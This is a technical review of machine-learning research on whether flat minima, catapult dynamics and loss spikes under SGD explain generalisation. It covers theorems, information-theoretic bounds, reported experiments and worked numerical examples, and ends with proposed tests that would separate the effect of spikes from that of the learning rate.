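Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which for two classes is called logistic loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that the result then fails. They place n inputs evenly between −1 and 1 and give them any labels at all, even random ones. They then construct a network that predicts every label correctly with a score of size γ. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is at most of order

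(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

With 100 inputs, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and about 0.0004 at γ = 20. The minimum becomes flatter as the network becomes more confident, because the logistic loss is nearly level once a prediction is confidently correct. A network can therefore memorise random labels and still be arbitrarily flat, so bad solutions can be flat. This result does not involve rescaling, unlike the earlier demonstration by Dinh and colleagues that good solutions can be sharp.

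Qiao and Wang also prove two positive results. If the weights stay bounded, as they tend to with a penalty on large weights, a flat solution cannot overfit badly. If gradient descent has found a solution that generalises to some extent, flatness guarantees nearly the best possible accuracy in the region where the true labels are uncertain. Predictions there are not confident, so the loss still has curvature and flatness still restricts the function.

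These results concern networks with one input, and they do not show that gradient descent reaches the solutions they describe. Still, they are a serious problem for arguments that extend findings about squared loss to ordinary classifiers. With cross-entropy, low sharpness may simply mean that the network is confident.

### The flattest solutions with many inputs

The June 2026 theorem of Vardhan and colleagues extends the positive results to many inputs, but only for networks whose Hessian trace is within a constant factor of the minimum. Its conditions on the data are also very strict. For n examples and m hidden units, the standard deviation of the label noise and the error with which a small network can approximate the true function must both be of order m^(−1/2) n^(−1/2 − c) for some constant c > 0. The excess test loss is then at most of order n^(−c), for c up to ½.

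With 10,000 examples, 20,000 hidden units and c = 0.1, the theorem requires noise of about 0.00003 for labels of size around 1, and it bounds the excess loss by about 0.4. Lowering the bound to 0.01 requires c = 0.5 and noise of about 0.0000007. These figures leave out constant factors, but in practice the theorem covers only data without noise. Overfitting usually means fitting noise, so the theorem leaves out the most important case.

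Vardhan and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. They drew the first-layer weights at random with a chosen alignment to the true directions, then solved for the output weights that fitted the data with the smallest trace. The flattest solution generalised for most activation functions, but not for the ReLU network learning a function of a single direction, even though the theorem covers this case and the labels had no noise. The simulations therefore support the theory only in part. They also do not test whether SGD finds such solutions, because the networks were not trained.

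### Bounds from information theory

Another approach asks how much the final weights reveal about the training set. If a different sample of examples would have led to almost the same weights, the network cannot have fitted the accidents of its own sample. Let I be the mutual information between the weights and the training set, which measures this dependence, and let R describe how widely the loss varies between examples. A standard theorem then says that, on average,

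generalisation gap ≤ √(2R²I/n).

With R = 1, n = 50,000 and I = 100, the bound is about 0.06. For SGD itself, I can be infinite, because real-valued weights can encode the whole training set in their digits. Theorists therefore imagine adding noise to the weights, which reduces the information they hold about the training set, and add the resulting change in loss to the bound. Noise along flat directions changes the loss little, so it can reduce I without adding much to the bound.

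Earlier bounds used the same imagined noise in the weights for every run. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, let that noise depend on everything that happened in the run, including the training data. In an approximate form of their bound, the main term is the squared difference between a run's final weights and the average final weights, multiplied by the curvature in that direction. A difference of 1 adds about 0.001 along a direction with curvature 0.001, and about 100 along a direction with curvature 100. By this bound, good generalisation depends on the loss being flat in the directions where solutions vary most from one training set to another.

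Peng and colleagues tested the new bound on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, using six networks for each setting. As the batch size shrank, the true generalisation gap fell, but an older bound grew. The new bound followed the true gap as the batch size and learning rate changed, and was only slightly larger.

The bound's accuracy is weaker evidence about flatness than it appears. The part that combines information and curvature almost vanished in the experiments, and most of the bound's value came from a term that depends on the gradient of the loss on new data. Peng and colleagues estimated this gradient from held-out examples and call the dependence the main limitation of their bound. A quantity that uses held-out data can track the generalisation gap for reasons unrelated to the shape of the training loss.

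## Do spikes in the training loss improve generalisation?

Andreyev and Beneventano saw curvature fall after the loss spiked, but they did not test whether the spikes lowered test error. If spikes do help, instability is useful in itself rather than just a side effect of a high learning rate or a small batch. The idea that spikes help came from work on large learning rates that did not involve batch noise.

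### Catapults without batch noise

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has a single input fixed at 1, a target of 0 and n hidden units with no activation function. If u and v are the weight vectors of the two layers, the output is f = u·v/√n and the loss is ½f². The sharpness at any minimum is λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n. One step of gradient descent gives exactly

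f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f and λ_new = λ − (ηf²/n)(4 − ηλ).

When n is large, the terms containing f²/n are negligible at first, so λ stays constant and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ. What happens next depends on the learning rate and the starting value of λ:

- Below η = 2/λ, the output shrinks to zero and the curvature hardly changes.
- Between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output grows until f²/n is no longer small. Then λ drops, and once it is below 2/η the output shrinks and training converges. This is the catapult.
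- Above 4/λ, the curvature rises along with the output, and training diverges.

For example, take n = 100, η = 1, and starting values λ = 3 and f = 1. The loss rises from 0.5 to about 41 in four steps. On the fifth step λ falls from 2.2 to 0.7, and it ends near 0.2, far below the stability limit of 2. This model has no equivalent of the progressive sharpening that pushes curvature back up to the limit in the cycle Damian and colleagues described.

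The growth takes about log n steps, so Lewkowycz and colleagues expected catapults within roughly the first 100 steps of training. In ReLU networks, they found that the highest workable learning rate was about 12/λ instead of 4/λ. A wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 reached its best test accuracy at learning rates between 2/λ and 12/λ.

In the model, a catapult can flatten a minimum without any batch noise. The accuracy result is weaker evidence that catapults improve generalisation. That network was trained with SGD, so batch noise was present, and every run had the same number of steps, so runs with a higher learning rate may have made more progress. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) avoids batch noise by using full-batch gradient descent and also finds the best generalisation in the catapult phase, but only for linear networks.

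### Spikes under SGD

In *Catapults in SGD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that the spikes in ordinary SGD training are catapults set off by particular batches. Their evidence relies on the tangent kernel, a matrix whose entry for training examples i and j is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on those two examples. Each entry measures how much a step that raises the output on one example also raises it on the other.

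Each eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern of errors across the training set. With a mean squared error loss, a gradient descent step multiplies the error in pattern k by about 1 − 2ηκ_k/N, where η is the learning rate and κ_k is the pattern's eigenvalue. Gradient descent therefore corrects the patterns with the largest eigenvalues fastest, and overshoots them first if the learning rate exceeds the critical rate N/κ₁.

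Zhu and colleagues first checked this with full-batch gradient descent on 128 CIFAR-10 images. They trained a fully connected network at a learning rate of 6, above its critical rate of 3.6, and split the loss into the part from the top five patterns and the part from the rest. The spike appeared only in the first part, while the second fell almost steadily. The network therefore keeps what it has learned in the other patterns, which explains why the loss returns so quickly to its level before a spike.

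Under SGD, each batch has its own kernel and therefore its own critical learning rate. In one test with single-example batches, Zhu and colleagues doubled the input and label of one example out of 100, which cut its critical rate to a quarter. When the learning rate was between that rate and the critical rates of the other examples, the loss spiked only when SGD drew the modified example. In three small networks trained on batches of 32 images, the learning rate was above the batch's critical rate on 95% to 97% of the steps that raised the training loss. These percentages cover only steps that raised the loss, so they do not measure how often the learning rate exceeded a batch's critical rate without causing a spike.

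The largest eigenvalue of the kernel also dropped at each spike and mostly rose or stayed level in between, including in a small residual network and a small vision transformer. These results are good evidence that many spikes under SGD are catapults, at least with squared loss and small training sets. They also explain why small batches cause more spikes. Curvature varies more between small batches, so the learning rate exceeds the critical rate for more batches.

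### Feature learning instead of flatness

Zhu and colleagues then asked why catapults might help generalisation, and their answer concerns which input features the network responds to, not the width of the minimum. For each training input x, they multiplied the gradient of the output with respect to x by its own transpose. The average of these matrices, called the average gradient outer product, shows which changes to the input affect the output most. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the network's matrix and that of the true function, and it is 1 when the network is sensitive to the right features in the right proportions.

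Their main synthetic task had 100 random inputs, and the label was the product of the first two plus a little noise. They trained a two-layer network on 2,000 examples until the training loss fell below 0.001, using the same learning rate for every batch size. A network equally sensitive to all 100 inputs would have an alignment of 0.14.

| Batch size | Test loss | Alignment with the true function |
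|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Always predicting 0 would give a test loss of about 1 on this task. The full-batch network therefore learned little that carried over to new data, although it fitted its training set. Training runs with smaller batches also had more catapults, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that catapults improve generalisation by improving feature learning.

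This account and the flat-minima account predict different results on tasks that need no feature learning. Zhu and colleagues tested such a task, where the label is proportional to the length of the input vector and all input coordinates therefore matter equally. Catapults improved neither the test loss nor the alignment on this task. Since catapults lower curvature on any task, flatness alone does not explain why they help on one task and not on the other.

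The evidence for the feature-learning account is still confounded. At a fixed learning rate, moving from a batch of 2,000 to a batch of 5 raises the noise scale 400-fold, so the table cannot separate catapults from other effects of small batches. Zhu and colleagues removed batch noise by using full-batch gradient descent and raised the learning rate several times during training, which set off a new catapult each time. Test loss or test error fell as the number of catapults grew, on three synthetic tasks and four image datasets, but the learning rate grew too, which could also explain the improvement.

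Their control for batch size also doesn't isolate the effect of catapults. When they cut the learning rate from half the full-batch critical rate to a fortieth of that rate, catapults disappeared and batch size hardly affected test performance. This fits their account, but a low learning rate also weakens the effect of batch noise, the limits on curvature and the implicit penalty on gradient variation.

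In these experiments, networks learned features better from starting weights ten times smaller than usual than from several catapults at the usual scale. They had a lower test loss and better alignment. With the usual starting weights, a wide network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Catapults may help mainly by moving the network out of that regime, and other ways of leaving it could work as well or better. For the image datasets, the "true" features came from a more accurate network, so alignment partly measures similarity to that network.

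### When a spike is certain

Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out when spikes happen in Lewkowycz's model under SGD with a batch size of 1. Every label is still 0, but the inputs s_i now differ in size, so example i has curvature a_i = λs_i². While the output is small, a step on example i multiplies it by about 1 − ηa_i. The logarithm of the output's size is then a sum of independent random terms, one per step. The average term is the log-drift

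G = Σ p_i ln|1 − ηa_i|,

where p_i is the probability of drawing example i. If every ηa_i is below 4, there are three cases.

- If G is positive, the output grows in the long run, and in a wide network a large spike is almost certain.
- If G is negative but some ηa_i is above 2, an unlucky run of draws can still cause a spike. Its probability shrinks with width roughly as (n/η)^(−ϑ/2), where ϑ is the positive number that solves Σ p_i |1 − ηa_i|^ϑ = 1.
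- If every ηa_i is below 2, each step shrinks the output and no spike is possible.

The earlier pair of examples with curvatures 0.2 and 3.8, drawn equally often, can fall into any of these cases.

| Learning rate | Multiplier for curvature 0.2 | Multiplier for curvature 3.8 | Log-drift | Large spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.105 | Impossible |
| 0.54 | 0.892 | −1.052 | −0.032 | Possible but rare |
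| 0.7 | 0.86 | −1.66 | 0.178 | Certain |

At η = 0.54, ϑ is about 10.4, so the chance that the output ever grows tenfold is roughly 10⁻¹⁰. Even if SGD drew only the sharp example, tenfold growth would take 46 steps. At η = 0.7, the output typically grows by about 20% per step, which multiplies it by 1,000 in about 39 steps. Spikes go from rare to certain at about η = 0.56, whereas full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 1.

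Gess and Heydecker also proved that, in this model, curvature falls mainly through large spikes. The chance that curvature falls substantially while the output stays small shrinks exponentially with the network's width, but the chance of a large spike shrinks only as a power of the width. That power can be small. In one of their examples with three inputs, a spike still has a probability of about 25% in a network with 10¹² hidden units.

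Higher curvature does not always make spikes more likely. If ηa_i is close to 1, a step on example i moves the output almost to zero and undoes the growth so far. Batch noise can therefore prevent a spike as well as cause one. For example, with η = 0.1 and curvatures of about 35 on 40% of draws and 14 on the other 60%, the average curvature is 22.4. This is above the full-batch limit of 20, so full-batch descent has a catapult, but the log-drift for SGD is −0.18, so a large spike is unlikely with SGD.

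These theorems explain how spikes flatten a minimum, but not whether the spikes improve test error. Every label is 0, so every minimum outputs 0 for every input, and sharp and flat minima therefore have the same test error. The results also cover only a batch size of 1 and one-dimensional inputs, with either no activation function or ReLU units that start from a special set of weights.

### Training schedules that cause spikes

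Gess and Heydecker suggest two ways to increase the chance of spikes that reduce curvature. Both change the order or frequency of the training examples, so they are a form of curriculum learning.

One way to make large spikes more likely is to use each example k times in a row before drawing another. This raises each multiplier to the power k and divides ϑ by k. For the two examples above, with η = 0.54 and n/η equal to one million, the formula gives a large spike a probability of about 10⁻³¹, ignoring constant factors. Repeating each example 14 times raises this to about 0.6%. In general, k only needs to grow logarithmically with n/η to keep the probability from shrinking as the network widens.

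The other is to draw the destabilising examples more often. Gess and Heydecker show that the smallest change to the sampling probabilities that makes a spike likely is to multiply p_i by |1 − ηa_i|^ϑ. At η = 0.54, SGD would then draw the sharp example about 85% of the time instead of half. If the curvature is unknown, they suggest taking one step on example i and estimating |1 − ηa_i| as the square root of the ratio of the new loss to the old one.

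Self-paced augmentation also chooses examples by their loss, but its control experiment suggested that it helps by leaving easy images easy. Gess and Heydecker's schedules would concentrate on the examples that disturb training most. The theory assumes that lower curvature improves test error, and the schedules would be worth using only if that were true.

### The region that unstable training explores

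With a constant learning rate, SGD does not settle at a single minimum, so a theory of generalisation can instead cover the whole region in which the weights keep moving. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) bounds the worst generalisation gap at any point in this region by a quantity it calls the sharpness dimension.

The dimension is computed from how the difference between two nearby copies of the weights changes when both train on the same minibatches. One step multiplies this small difference by the matrix I − ηH_B, where H_B is the minibatch Hessian. The stretching rates are the average logarithms of this matrix's singular values, each taken at its worst point in the region. Differences grow in a direction with a positive rate and shrink in one with a negative rate. The rates are added from the largest down for as long as the total stays at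 or above zero. The dimension is the number of rates added, plus the total divided by the size of the next rate. With rates 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the first three total 0.2, so the dimension is 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4.

If the loss lies between 0 and B, the main term of the bound is

2B √(4D ln(1/δ)/N),

where D is the dimension and δ is the resolution at which the proof covers the region. A further term measures how strongly the region depends on the training set. With N = 50,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the main term is 0.12 for a dimension of 10, but it passes 1, and so says nothing, at about 680.

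The theorem shows that unstable training can generalise, because the weights may move in far fewer dimensions than the network has parameters. It does not show that instability helps, since more or larger positive rates raise the dimension and loosen the bound. If every rate is negative, the dimension is zero.

Tuci and colleagues compared the dimension with the generalisation gap over grids of learning rates and batch sizes. In a network with 12,960 weights trained on MNIST, the dimension followed the gap more closely than the other measures, while the largest stretching rate alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap. In a larger MNIST network, the dimension had the highest correlation across the whole grid, but it did about as well as several other measures when only the learning rate or only the batch size varied.

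They also trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on a small collection of Wikipedia text. Under AdamW, networks with a lower largest Hessian eigenvalue had larger gaps in loss, while versions of the dimension rose and fell with the gap. This is further evidence against using the largest eigenvalue to predict generalisation. But the experiments measured neither the number of spikes nor the variance of the loss, so they provide no direct evidence about whether spikes help.

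### Spikes with other causes

A spike cannot lead to a flatter region if the loss has the same curvature everywhere. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced spikes on such a loss, ½θ², using Adam. As in the networks of Tang and colleagues, the effective learning rate rose while gradients stayed small, until training became unstable. In one run this happened at step 782, but Adam's running average of squared gradients did not catch up with the growing gradient until step 845. With shorter averaging windows, the average rose immediately and the loss only oscillated slightly.

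The same mechanism seems to operate in language models. Bai and colleagues trained one with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens and found that shortening the averaging window for squared gradients made spikes less frequent. In supplementary experiments with Transformers, they classified spikes as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic. They conclude that whether to suppress a spike depends on the case, and that nobody can yet tell the types apart precisely.

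Normalisation layers can cause spikes when combined with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) describe the mechanism in *Weight-norm Criticality*. Halving the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the loss unchanged but quadruples the curvature in those weights. Weight decay keeps shrinking them until the curvature passes 2/η and the loss spikes. In their experiments with fully connected networks on MNIST, stronger weight decay caused larger spikes with normalisation but not without it. It also led to solutions with a larger top Hessian eigenvalue. More spiking therefore went with sharper minima, contrary to what the catapult account would suggest.

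Rounding can cause spikes too. Computers usually store the numbers in neural networks to about seven significant digits. Once a classifier's score for one class exceeds all the others by about 17, rounding can drop the other scores' exponentials from the sum used to compute the loss. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) studies "slingshots", repeated spikes that appear late in training. The spikes disappeared when the computer used about 16 digits, even if only for the scores and the loss. Some researchers had linked slingshots to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

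The causes of spikes in the largest language models are less clear. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) describes them as not fully understood, and finds that spikes also occur in simple models whose features are fixed, where they cannot improve feature learning. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example of a catapult in a model with only two weights. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and training settles at a curvature of 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11. But the paper leaves open whether spikes in large runs are catapults, crossings of a stability limit or escapes from a valley. It also notes that the developers of PaLM, a large Google language model, dealt with spikes by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some data, so they evidently did not consider them useful.

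*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with unusually high loss removed the major spikes in a language model with 162 million weights, but made the training loss worse overall. This might mean the spikes were useful, but the method also discarded some of the most informative training data. The result concerns training loss, so it does not show how removing spikes affects generalisation.

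### Separating spikes from the learning rate

A high learning rate causes catapults and also has other effects that could lower test error. In the full-batch experiments of Geiping and colleagues, accuracy rose considerably once gradient clipping limited the spikes that came with a high learning rate, so large spikes were harmful on balance, at least in that case.

No published study seems to have tested whether the variance of the minibatch loss predicts test error when learning rate and batch size are fixed. The closest evidence is about gradient variance, which Jiang and colleagues found was only weakly related to the generalisation gap among networks that differed in depth, width or dropout. But loss variance can behave quite differently from gradient variance.

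A direct test would be to train many copies of a network with identical settings but different random batches. At several points in each run, researchers would freeze the weights and measure the loss on many random batches, so that the variance came only from sampling. They would then compare this variance, and the number of spikes, with the final test error.

Intervening on catapults would be more informative still. Before each step, Zhu and colleagues' critical rate can show whether the batch will cause a catapult. One group of runs could shorten only the steps that would cause catapults, and a control group could shorten the same number of randomly chosen steps by the same factors. If catapults help, the first group should have a higher test error than the control group. If the benefit comes from the high learning rate on ordinary steps, the first group's test error should be no higher.
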